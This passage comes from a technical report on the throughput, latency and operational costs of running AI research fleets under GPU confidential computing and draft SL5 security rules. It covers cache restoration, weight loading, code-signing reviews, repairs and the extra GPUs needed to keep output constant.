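The KV cache also moves within a server when GPU memory is short and the server moves the caches of paused conversations to CPU memory. Agents pause often while they wait for tools, so a busy agent fleet may save and restore caches constantly.

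Yin and Wang tested cache restoration with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on one B300. Requests kept displacing one another's caches, and each returning request had to restore about 1.1 GiB. Time to first token rose from 405 ms in normal mode to 935 ms in confidential mode, an increase of 131%. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, the increase was 43%.

Turning off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling reduced the B300 figure to 413 ms, within 2% of normal. Yin and Wang conclude that the bulk copies had been competing with decode's small copies for the same secure channel.

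Slow copying alone cannot explain the original delay. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, copying 1.1 GiB should take about 21 ms in normal mode and 105 ms in confidential mode, but the observed difference between modes was 530 ms, not 84 ms. The recovered time of 413 ms is only 8 ms above normal, which is also less than the copying speeds predict. The server may have copied data while doing other work, or it may have restored less than 1.1 GiB. Yin and Wang mention elsewhere that vLLM's default settings saved gigabytes to CPU memory but restored only megabytes, so saving caches that were never reused may have caused much of the delay.

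A second fix fits that explanation. Yin and Wang made vLLM save only pieces of cache it had seen at least twice. On the RTX Pro 6000, this cut the saved data from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the time to first token in confidential mode fell from 1,615 to 544 ms.

Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep caches on the GPU and avoid moving them at all. That is too strict for long conversations, because the alternative to restoring a cache is repeating the prefill. Restoring is faster whenever:

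cache size ÷ copy speed < prefill time

Restoring a 10 GB cache takes about 0.2 seconds at normal B300 speed and 0.9 seconds in confidential mode. If repeating the prefill would take three seconds, restoring is faster in both modes. For a short conversation whose prefill takes half a second, restoring is faster at normal speed, but repeating the prefill is faster in confidential mode.

### Loading the weights

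Yin and Wang also timed how long it took to load GPT-OSS-120B, which occupies 59 GiB in 15 files, onto one confidential GPU. They tried five methods:

| Loading method | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287 s | 287 s |
| Default file format, eight threads | 57 s | 67 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36 s | 37 s |
| With a reusable pool of eight CUDA contexts | 20 s | 20 s |
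| With the pool set up in advance and closed in the background | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

The last two methods use several CUDA contexts because each extra one adds bandwidth in confidential mode. Eight contexts copy different parts of the weights at once, and the loader then assembles the parts in the GPU's memory. Opening a set of eight takes 5.2 seconds, and closing it takes 3.9. When Yin and Wang opened a new context for each file, loading took 254 seconds, hardly better than the default. Their best result, 8.4 seconds, was with the contexts already open, so loading could take about five seconds longer if they had to be opened first.

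The 34-fold slowdown in model loading that Yin and Wang report compares a slow loader with a fast one. They ran all five methods in confidential mode and give no loading time for normal mode. The default loader moved only 0.22 GB/s, about a fiftieth of what a single context can carry, so it was slow mainly because its software was inefficient. Some of that inefficiency would probably remain with confidential mode off.

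An operator can get most of the improvement without the new loader, since using eight threads cuts the time by 80%. If a terabyte of weights is spread over eight GPUs, each has to load 125 GB. If all eight load in parallel at the single-GPU rates, the default method takes over nine minutes and the best one about 17 seconds, though the best one would need storage that can supply about 60 GB/s. Ordinary servers can use GPUDirect Storage to copy data to the GPU without passing it through the CPU, but on secured servers this probably faces the same barrier as GPUDirect RDMA.

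### Swapping between models

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of both modes. The team, from the University of Murcia and IBM Research, used one H100 to serve three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The GPU held only one model at a time, so the server had to keep replacing it as requests arrived for all three. In each 20-minute run, requests came at irregular intervals, in bursts, or at a rate that rose gradually to a peak and then fell.

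Normal mode completed 45–70% more requests, which means that confidential mode lost 31–41% of normal throughput. Latency was 20–30% lower in normal mode. The team also counted the share of requests that finished within a time limit:

| Time limit | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Loaded models processed requests at about the same rate in both modes, so Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute the loss to loading. Even in normal mode, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference. The test is close to a worst case, because each answer was only 50 tokens long and all three models' weights, about 60 GB, could have fit in the GPU's 80 GB of memory at once.

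A fleet that runs many copies of one model would rarely swap models. A lab doing AI research might swap more often, for instance to evaluate a series of fine-tuned versions or to update the serving copies during reinforcement learning.

### Restarts, scaling and failover

How much capacity slow loading uses up depends on how often it happens. With the B300 loading times for GPT-OSS-120B, the share of a GPU's time spent loading would be:

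| Frequency of loading | Default loader (287 s) | Eight threads (57 s) | Best loader (8.4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 0.33% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Once an hour | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Server failures add little to the capacity lost to loading. If each server in a fleet of 1,000 fails once a month, the fleet has about 1.4 failures an hour. At 287 seconds per reload, loading would keep an average of about a tenth of one server out of service. The time to diagnose and repair the faults would matter far more.

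Slow loading does more harm when demand changes suddenly. If a replacement server takes five minutes to load a model, the operator has to either keep spare servers running with the weights already in memory or let requests queue. Yin and Wang argue that adding and removing confidential GPUs on demand is practical when loading takes 8.4 seconds, but not when it takes 287. An internal research fleet that always has a backlog of work needs this flexibility less than a public chatbot does.

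Loading is only the last part of a confidential restart. If the GPU's driver shuts down, the encryption keys it shares with the GPU are lost, and according to NVIDIA's operations guide, the two cannot establish new keys until a reset has wiped the GPU. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to keep the driver running between jobs. After a full restart, the virtual machine has to boot and pass attestation before it receives the key to the weights. Asad and Grunseid did not time either step, so total recovery time is longer than the loading figures by an unknown amount.

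Some restarts may be unavoidable. As of August 2025, NVIDIA's single-GPU confidential mode on Blackwell could not replace its encryption keys while running. The same limitation forces occasional restarts in Hopper's multi-GPU mode.

### Traffic between buildings

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows an SL5 network to span several sites, but all traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series. The devices must come from different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one does not expose the data. Each must also meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. The draft does not specify how fast the devices must be.

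With two devices at each end, a message passes through four. Even if each one added a full millisecond, a round trip would take only 8 ms longer, while a thousand kilometres of fibre adds about 10 ms. An agent that made 1,000 sequential exchanges with another site would take 8 seconds longer to finish its task.

Text also needs little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, 10 million tokens per second is 40 MB/s, or about a third of a gigabit per second. Datasets and experiment logs could need far more, and the connection can run no faster than its slower device.

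The draft's other rules restrict a fleet much more. No network may directly connect two weight enclaves, the single-building networks that hold the weights, so a lab that trains a model at one site has to carry the weights to other sites on encrypted drives. If copying, transporting and loading a terabyte takes six hours, the average speed is 46 MB/s. That is acceptable for an occasional new model, but it rules out training methods in which distant sites exchange updates every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether several encryptors in series could make long-distance links safe enough to relax this rule.

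Hardware must also cap the rate at which data leaves each enclave, so that a thief would need an unacceptably long time to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a number. If a lab wanted the theft of a terabyte to take a year:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 32,000 bytes per second ≈ 8,000 tokens per second

In Asad and Grunseid's test of MiniMax-M2.7 with 128 requests, one eight-GPU server produced about 5,700 tokens per second. An enclave with thousands of GPUs would therefore have to keep nearly all its output inside to stay under the cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. Compression would also help. The draft places AI-run experiments outside the enclaves, so the cap could slow a research fleet more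 than encryption does, unless most of what the agents write is reasoning that nobody outside needs.

### What TDISP and Vera Rubin are meant to change

TDISP is a standard for bringing a device such as a GPU into the confidential virtual machine's trusted area. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how it works with a second standard, IDE, which encrypts the physical link. Once the virtual machine and the GPU have established trust, they exchange data directly instead of through a bounce buffer. IDE protects the data in transit, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt each copy in software.

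The CPU and GPU must both support the standards, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Asad and Grunseid add that direct network transfers require a network card that supports TDISP.

The hardware is further along than the software. In an undated Intel and NVIDIA article, *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, Ferron-Jones and Middleton describe Intel's Xeon 6 processors and NVIDIA's confidential computing as "architecturally prepared" for TDX Connect, Intel's version of this technology. Both Blackwell studies used Xeon 6 processors but still had to rely on bounce buffers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

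Vera Rubin NVL72 enlarges the trusted area to a whole rack, which NVIDIA describes as one security domain. Prefill and decode could then run on different GPUs in the same rack and exchange KV caches over encrypted NVLink. A faster link, NVLink-C2C, also connects the CPUs and GPUs, and it could speed up model loading and cache restoration if it avoids the bounce buffer.

NVIDIA announced the rack's confidential mode at the CES trade show in January 2026. Partners would begin selling the systems in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). In July, Roach saw a rack running OpenAI workloads at NVIDIA (*Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, 2026). NVIDIA is also working with the Japanese company Noetra on an installation of 27,500 Rubin GPUs. None of this shows how fast the racks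 run in confidential mode.

| Technology | Status in late 2026 | Published speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell | In use | Academic tests on Hopper; only vendors' tests on Blackwell |
| GPUDirect RDMA on Hopper and Blackwell | Not supported | None |
| TDISP between CPU and GPU | Hardware prepared, software not yet shipping for the B200 system tested | None found |
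| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Racks running; NVIDIA lists confidential mode as supported | NVIDIA promises near-normal speed without figures; no independent test found |

NVIDIA launched the bare-metal version of its confidential computing on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). This version removes the virtual machine, but no published test shows whether it also removes the slow copies.

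Even with a rack-wide trusted area, a fleet that sends KV caches between racks, or splits a model across them, would need to bring its network cards into the trusted area. NVIDIA's confidential computing page does not state that GPUDirect RDMA will work in confidential mode on Rubin.

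## What do signed-code rules and restricted operator access cost?

Signed-code rules and restricted access do not slow a server that is working normally, but they delay anyone who wants to change the software, find a fault or study the model. Published measurements cover only the last of these delays. In confidential mode, a tool for reading a model's internals took about a third longer. No AI developer appears to have published how much longer releases or repairs take under SL5-style rules, so any estimate has to assume the delay.

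### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a complete standard would contain more rules than these:

| Subject | Rule in the draft | Effect on a serving team |
|---|---|---|
| Code beside the weights | Only tested, signed and approved programs may run in a weight enclave | Every change waits for testing and approval |
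| Code on the GPU | The GPU checks signatures, down to individual kernels | Kernels that a server now compiles at start-up would need signing first |
| Interactive coding | Prohibited in weight enclaves | Engineers cannot try a fix on a live server |
| Operations on weights or their keys | Two people approve, including one with the highest clearance | Both have to be available |
| Secure areas | Two authorised people are always present, and others need an escort | A repair takes at least two people |
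| Devices in secure areas | No wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls | A technician cannot call a colleague or supplier from the machine |
| Data from outside, including code | Stays in a staging area until it passes screening | Suppliers' updates arrive later |

Signing each kernel does not fully protect the weights, because an attacker who controls the host might copy them out piece by piece by running approved kernels in an unapproved order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the GPU's firmware could check the order, or that a lab could use only large combined kernels that it has verified. Either way, engineers would have to check how each new kernel behaves in combination with the others. Their draft lists as an open question whether these methods are feasible for inference, training and interpretability.

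The access rules may also affect far more people than data-centre technicians. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and the highest, SenL-5, is for people with custody of the weights. Every terminal on the SL5 network has to be in a secure area, even at a remote office, and only SenL-5 holders may enter such an area without an escort. Under a literal reading, a researcher who only uses the network would need SenL-5 clearance or an escort all day. This conflicts with the draft's aim of supporting rapid prototyping on the same network, so a later version may have to separate office terminals from server rooms.

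### One change, from writing to deployment

Suppose an engineer writes a faster attention kernel the same week NVIDIA releases a driver patch. The draft does not prescribe a build process, so the build stage below follows the enclave design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

| Stage | New kernel | Driver patch | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The engineer writes it outside the enclave and tries it there | It enters through the staging area | Screening of the patch, plus human review if the screening flags it |
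| Testing | Reviewers check its results, its speed and whether it could leak weights | The lab tests it with its own serving software, without source code for the closed parts | Reviewers' time |
| Build | Two separate builds have to produce identical files | The lab rebuilds the server image around the patch | Any unexplained difference between builds |
| Approval | The lab signs the image and adds it to the approved list | The same | Availability of the approvers |
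| Roll-out | Servers finish their requests, restart, pass attestation and reload the weights | The same, with a GPU reset | Capacity that the fleet can spare |
| Check | Engineers compare throughput before and after | The same | A disappointing result, which sends the change back to the start |

The last stage could cause the most delay. On an ordinary server, an engineer who sees an unexpected slowdown can add logging, change a setting and try again within minutes. In a weight enclave, the extra logging is new code and needs its own release. If a release takes two days, ten successive attempts take almost three weeks. Good tests outside the enclave reduce the number of attempts, but they cannot reproduce every problem that depends on the real model and its traffic.

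Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed enclave program might not need frequent changes, because it is a generic loader that can run many different models. A lab could then replace one fine-tuned version of a model with another without reviewing any code. Performance work would still require review, because it changes the kernels and the scheduler. Asad and Grunseid needed several changes to SGLang to remove most of the performance loss on a single GPU, and a lab that had frozen its software before those patches would have kept the slower version.

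Verma and Drean expect NVIDIA to move some of these optimisations into later drivers, so that serving programs no longer have to supply them. A fleet that adopts drivers slowly would get those optimisations late and run longer with any security flaws that the new drivers fix.

### What a late release costs

The loss from one late improvement is easy to estimate:

lost output, in days at the old speed = relative gain in throughput × days of delay

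If a kernel that raises throughput by 5% arrives ten days late, the fleet loses half a day's output. The worker-thread patch for SGLang, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, would raise decode throughput by 54% at the same concurrency. If that patch were ten days late, the fleet would lose more than five days' output.

If improvements arrive steadily, the fleet is always behind by the length of the review. Suppose that better software doubles throughput every year:

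throughput loss = 1 − 2^(−delay in days ÷ 365)

| Extra delay on every release | Throughput loss |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2% |
| 2 weeks | 2.6% |
| 2 months | 11% |

The annual doubling is an assumption, and a mature serving system might improve more slowly. Even so, a review that takes days has little effect on performance, while one that takes months could reduce it more than encryption does on well-patched servers.

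The calculation also assumes that reviewers keep up with proposed changes. Thiergart and colleagues let code run elsewhere on the SL5 network before it has passed "the full human review process", which implies that people review whatever goes into an enclave. If AI agents propose 50 useful changes a week and the reviewers can approve 20, the backlog grows by 30 a week. The lab then has to combine changes, pick the most valuable ones or hire more reviewers. AI could help review the changes, but the draft warns that attackers may write code to deceive AI reviewers.

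### Tuning and fault-finding without GPU profilers

Confidential mode takes away many of the tools engineers would use to prepare such a release. They lose the GPU's counters, event timers and profiler. They also lose breakpoints and traces, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the features a TEE disables. NVIDIA restricts precise timers because small differences in timing can reveal what a program is processing.

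*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that engineers can still profile the program on the CPU, time labeled sections of its work, trace its requests to the operating system, and measure total throughput. With these methods, Asad and Grunseid could see commands leaving the CPU for the GPU, but not what happened to them afterward.

Such tools are good at finding a scheduler that waits for a copy, which is the largest single-GPU problem in confidential mode. They are much less useful for problems inside NVIDIA's driver or firmware, such as the unexplained jump in launch overhead in Blackwell's multi-GPU mode. Engineers can still run a full profiler on the same GPU in normal mode, but the delays that confidential mode causes don't occur there.

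The readings that operators can still see may also mislead them. In the early run that showed a false 16% loss, the GPU reported 100% utilisation and drew extra power while producing fewer tokens. An operator could easily have mistaken this for heavy load. Restarting cleared the fault, but in a hardened fleet a restart also requires a new attestation and reloading the weights.

Losing accurate timing can slow a server without any error message. During automatic kernel selection in confidential mode, the usual timer can return a negative number, so the autotuner may choose a slow kernel with a negative reading over a fast kernel with a correct one.

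Asad and Grunseid tested their fix, a different GPU timer, together with their other patches, so its share of the recovered speed is unknown. A lab could also run the autotuner outside the enclave on identical GPUs and submit only the fastest kernels for review. That would leave less code to sign, but it would miss any kernel whose relative speed changes in confidential mode.

### Tools that read a model's internals

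Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. They may train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a concept in the activations, or alter the activations to steer the model's behaviour. The post *vLLM-Lens* introduces a vLLM plugin for this work, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, and reports that the plugin ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU.

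Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested vLLM-Lens in confidential mode on eight H200s with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the confidential platform.

| Setup | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
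| Standard vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| vLLM-Lens, which requires eager mode | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The post's main text gives a range of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, but its table lists separate figures for that model, 6.7% with CUDA graphs and 33.4% with vLLM-Lens, so the times above probably come from another model. A 33–38% increase in time corresponds to a 25–28% loss in throughput. The post does not report how many times the team repeated the test.

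The vLLM-Lens plugin attaches short Python hooks to the model that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A CUDA graph replays recorded GPU work without running any Python, so the hooks would be skipped. vLLM-Lens therefore turns graphs off and runs in eager mode. Standard vLLM in eager mode loses nearly as much speed as the plugin does, so most of the slowdown comes from turning graphs off rather than from the hooks.

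Researchers lose much more speed by giving up graphs than by turning on confidential mode. With vLLM-Lens on an ordinary server, the test took 3.5 times as long as with standard vLLM and graphs. Confidential mode raised that to 4.9 times. The penalty may be larger on Blackwell, where confidential mode slows each launch more than on Hopper.

McCann-Sayles and Verma propose running only the layers with hooks in eager mode and leaving the others in graphs, but nobody had built this when they wrote. If a researcher needed hooks on three of 60 layers, and the penalty depended on the number of layers in eager mode, confidential mode would add about 0.08 seconds in this test instead of 0.60. If a probe rarely changes, engineers could instead record it in the graph as ordinary GPU work.

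The signing rule could slow interpretability research more than the lost graphs do. In this exploratory work, researchers look at a result, write a few lines of code and look again. The draft requires interpretability work on the protected model to happen inside the weight enclave, where interactive coding is forbidden and each new hook would have to pass review.

Pour Demain's design for outside audits suggests a partial solution. An approved program offers a fixed set of operations, such as recording activations, steering the model or tracing which experts it uses. Researchers would choose layers and settings without submitting new code. They could ask many questions quickly, but a new method would still have to wait for review. The lab would also have to check that no combination of permitted requests could reveal the weights.

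### Repairs and outages

For hardware faults, the cost depends on how many hours the rules add to each repair:

servers out of use = failures per hour × added hours per failure

If finding two authorised people and an escort for the supplier's technician adds four hours to each repair, a fleet of 1,000 servers with 1.4 failures an hour will have about six more servers out of service at any time, or 0.6% of its capacity. If it adds a day, the loss is 3.3%, and at three days it reaches 10%. Spare servers would hide the delay from users, but the fleet would need roughly as many spares as the delay keeps out of service.

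Quick repairs also require enough vetted staff. To keep two people on site at all hours, a lab needs:

2 people × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per person = 8.4 people

That means at least nine SenL-5 holders per site, before allowing for holidays and illness. The wages are small compared with the cost of a large GPU cluster, but vetting could limit how quickly a lab fills the posts. The draft calls for interviews with each candidate and their referees, and for a new check every 13 months. It allows provisional access during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards.

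Two-person approval should add little delay to routine restarts if the lab automates them. Two people can approve the rule under which a server receives its key, and attestation can then enforce that rule at each restart. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. If a person had to connect it for every restart, the same fleet would need about 33 connections a day. Waiting 15 minutes for each connection would take longer than loading a terabyte of weights onto a server, even with vLLM's default loader.

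A bad software release is more serious because it can affect every server at once. An on-call engineer cannot log in from home and has to travel to a secure office. Under the NIST text that the draft adopts, organisations should consider the risk of two-person approval when public safety requires an immediate response, but an ordinary outage would seldom qualify. A lab can limit the damage by installing new software on a few servers first and approving a return to the previous version in advance.

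There is little evidence from real incidents. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about bugs that had degraded Claude's answers. The company said its privacy and security controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the bugs harder to identify and reproduce. It did not estimate the delay, and it also blamed the bugs' varying symptoms across hardware platforms and evaluations that had missed the problem. Those controls protected users' data rather than the weights, but an SL5 lab would face the same difficulty if its engineers could not inspect a failing server.

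Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System as a cloud platform that gives its operators no access to customers' workloads, a property that an outside reviewer checked. A large provider can evidently run servers that its own staff cannot inspect. However, Amazon's customers can usually still log in to their own virtual machines to find faults. In a weight enclave, the lab is both operator and customer, and it cannot open an interactive coding session in either role.

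The remaining evidence is judgement. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) argued that the strict separation of information typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also considered government clearances too slow for the industry and doubted that engineers would move to remote data centres. The draft proposes private vetting and secure offices in cities such as San Francisco to address such concerns, but does not estimate the cost that would remain.

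*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a lab's head of security, argues that measures introduced in a hurry would hurt productivity much more than ones prepared early. This claim is plausible but unmeasured. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from IST, the think tank whose chief executive co-leads the project, lists working prototypes among the planned results. Trials of these prototypes could provide better figures if they recorded how long each release and repair took with and without the new rules.

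### What can stay outside the enclave

The strongest reply to these concerns is that most research code doesn't need access to the weights. Under the draft, experiments written by a protected model run outside the enclave, on isolated machines with limited privileges, and their code does not need full human review.

| Work | Location | Full review and signing? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written experiments on lower-risk models | Isolated machines outside the enclave | No |
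| Data analysis and early tests of new kernels | Isolated machines outside the enclave | No |
| Shared tools outside the isolated machines | SL5 network | The lab balances approval against speed |
| Serving, training or fine-tuning the protected model | Weight enclave | Yes |
| Interpretability on the protected model | Weight enclave | Yes |

Under this arrangement, the part of research that involves the most trial and error needs no review. An agent can write a hundred training scripts for small models, run them all and discard 99. Kernel engineers can also time most kernels on a stand-in model with the same dimensions as the real model but random weights. These timings are less reliable for mixture-of-experts models and speculative decoding, where speed depends on what the real model computes.

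The exemption ends when the lab applies a successful experiment to its strongest model. A new training method, a change to the model's architecture or a faster way to serve it then has to pass testing and signing. Experiments that only make sense on the strongest model, such as studying an ability that smaller models lack, need approved code from the start. In reinforcement learning, the agent's test programs can run outside the enclave, but the code that generates its answers and updates its weights must run inside. Results that leave the enclave also count towards the draft's cap on outgoing data.

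## What do the overheads add up to for a fleet doing AI research?

Suppose a lab runs its research agents on 100,000 GPUs. To keep the same output in confidential mode, it would need about 3,100 more GPUs if throughput fell by 3%, 8,100 more if it fell by 7.5% and 42,900 more if it fell by 30%. Without the extra GPUs, a lab adding computing power as fast as leading labs have been would reach each level of output about one week, three weeks or three months later. Agents read long contexts and write short outputs, so on well-patched servers the loss is probably closer to 7.5% than to 3%.

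### Extra GPUs, power and money

The size of the fleet is an input that each lab has to supply:

GPUs in the fleet (*N*) = copies of the model × GPUs per copy

If confidential mode removes a share *o* of throughput, each GPU does only (1 − *o*) of its former work. Keeping total output constant therefore takes:

extra GPUs = *N* × (1 ÷ (1 − *o*) − 1)

The 3% case is close to the result for MiniMax-M2.7 on patched software with long answers. The 7.5% case is the largest loss NVIDIA reported for Qwen3.5-397B, and the 30% case is the smallest loss for Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unpatched software.

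The power and price figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures computing power in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the H100's rated speed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents using 1.9 gigawatts of power, or 1.1 kilowatts each.

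Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI's fleet averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents that year, so each cost about $16,000. GPU prices have since risen by about 30%, which brings the yearly cost of each to about $21,000.

| Throughput loss | Extra GPUs for a fleet of 100,000 | Extra power | Extra cost per year |
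|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,093 | 3.4 MW | $65 million |
| 7.5% | 8,108 | 8.8 MW | $170 million |
| 30% | 42,857 | 47 MW | $900 million |

The last two columns treat each GPU as one H100-equivalent. A Blackwell GPU counts as more than one, so a fleet of 100,000 Blackwells would cost more and use more power. In NVIDIA's test, each B300 could draw up to 1,100 watts, not counting CPUs, network equipment and cooling.

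GPUs rented at short notice can cost far more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, which would raise the cost of the 30% case to about $2.1 billion a year.

We can apply the same percentages to a whole lab's budget. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, based on the third quarter of 2026. A lab that spent half of such a budget on inference in confidential mode would pay about $0.6 billion, $1.6 billion or $8.6 billion a year to make up the lost throughput.

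Verma and Drean suggest planning for an overhead of about 14% on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell when unadapted servers run at full load, but they do not say whether these figures are lost throughput or added time per token. To maintain its output at a 30% overhead, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs needs 30,000 more if the overhead is added time, or 42,857 more if it is lost throughput.

Confidential mode is also only part of the total. Losses from separate causes multiply:

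remaining throughput = (1 − encryption loss) × (1 − loss from late releases) × (1 − loss from slow repairs)

With a 3% encryption loss, two-week reviews of new software and four extra hours per repair, the fleet keeps 0.97 × 0.974 × 0.994 = 0.939 of its throughput. To make up the 6.1% loss, it needs about 6,500 extra GPUs, more than twice as many as for encryption alone. With a 30% encryption loss, two-month reviews and an extra day per repair, it loses 40% of its throughput and needs about 66,000 extra GPUs. The losses from delayed software assume that better software doubles throughput every year.

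### From lost throughput to days of delay

Extra GPUs may be hard to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a model in which the world's capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage soon, especially for long-context agent work.

Scarcity has already raised the price Anthropic pays for computing. Its $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term commitments at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

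A lab that cannot buy its way out of the loss has to wait for its normal growth to make up the difference. If its computing power multiplies by *g* each year, a fleet that has lost a share *o* catches up with its former output after *t* years, when:

(1 − *o*) × *g*^*t* = 1

*t* = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *o*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. For 2026, it cites forecasts that the electrical capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3. With more efficient chips, that again comes to about four times the computing power. Other current measures give somewhat different delays:

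| Yearly growth factor | What it measures | Delay at 3% loss | At 7.5% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leading labs' computing power, 2026 forecast | 8 days | 21 days | 94 days |
| 3 | OpenAI's spending on computing | 10 days | 26 days | 119 days |
| 4.6 | Capacity for agent inference | 7 days | 19 days | 85 days |
| 2.6 | Computing capacity | 12 days | 30 days | 136 days |

The last two growth factors come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a list of short analyses, and are based on chip sales. Capacity for agent inference grew faster than raw computing power. The spending figure is the least direct measure, because prices and chips both changed during the year.

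A fleet that is 21 days behind this year will still be 21 days behind next year if *o* and *g* stay the same. But if growth slows, the same loss causes a longer delay. With growth of 50% a year, the three delays would be 27, 70 and 321 days. Epoch AI expects the leading labs' growth to slow within a few years unless the whole industry builds data centres much faster, so a lab planning an SL5 fleet for 2029 should not assume that its computing power will still quadruple every year.

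The formula also assumes that research output depends only on how many tokens the agents produce. A lab needs computing power for experiments too, and the SL5 draft lets many of these run outside the weight enclaves. If half of a lab's computing power served agents in confidential mode and the other half ran unprotected experiments at full speed, the lab would need a smaller increase in total computing power to keep both kinds of work constant. The delays at *g* = 4 would then fall to 4, 10 and 51 days.

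The delay could also be longer because the formula leaves out training losses and the time needed to build a secure facility and move into it. Training losses on protected servers ranged from 10% to 32% in the published Blackwell and Hopper tests. For a lab held back mainly by training, those losses would mean a delay of 28 to 102 days at *g* = 4.

The largest uncertainty is whether AI research speeds itself up. If agents find better algorithms, and those algorithms make the next agents more productive, a lab that does less research this month will also improve more slowly next month. Its lag would then grow instead of staying constant. If progress depends mostly on how long experiments or human decisions take, some of the lost tokens would hardly matter.

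### Why extra GPUs barely help a single agent

An agent working on one problem often has to finish each step before it can plan the next. More GPUs let the lab run more agents, but each agent still has to generate its tokens in order.

On one confidential B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 5.63 ms per token with the worker-thread patch, about the same as in normal mode, and 8.68 ms without it. For an agent that has to generate 200,000 tokens in sequence:

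patched: 200,000 × 5.63 ms = 1,126 s = 18.8 minutes

unpatched: 200,000 × 8.68 ms = 1,736 s = 28.9 minutes

The unpatched server makes the agent wait ten minutes (54%) longer. These times probably come from a small model, and a frontier model would usually be slower. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) estimated a median of 61.3 tokens per second, or 16.3 ms per token, for OpenAI's coding agent Codex once it had started writing. At that speed, 200,000 tokens take 54 minutes. If confidential mode added the same 3.05 ms to each token, the agent would still wait ten minutes longer, but that would be only 19% of its writing time.

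Most agents also spend time waiting for tools, such as a test suite or a search through files. In the TraceLab data, an average step produced about 520 tokens and was followed by 16.8 seconds of tool time. At that rate, 200,000 tokens would take about 380 steps and 107 minutes of tool time. The whole task would take 126 minutes on the patched B200 and 136 on the unpatched one, a difference of 8%. The percentage difference would be even smaller for an agent that waits hours for training runs.

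With so many steps, a delay at the start of each one matters too, and measuring only time per token would miss it. On eight GPUs with patched software, confidential mode added about 0.8 seconds to each MiniMax-M2.7 request, however long the answer was. Over 380 steps that comes to about five minutes, half of what the agent lost to slower tokens on the unpatched B200.

Extra GPUs can speed up a single agent by letting each server handle fewer requests at once. With 128 concurrent requests, the confidential MiniMax server took an average of 22.4 ms per token for each request, including the time to read prompts, compared with 21.2 ms in normal mode. With 64 requests, the confidential server took 16.2 ms. Halving the load could therefore make a lab's confidential agents faster than in normal mode at full load, but the lab would need 45% more confidential servers than at full load to produce the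 same total output. It might do this for a few urgent projects and leave the rest of the fleet at full load.

### What research agents ask of a server

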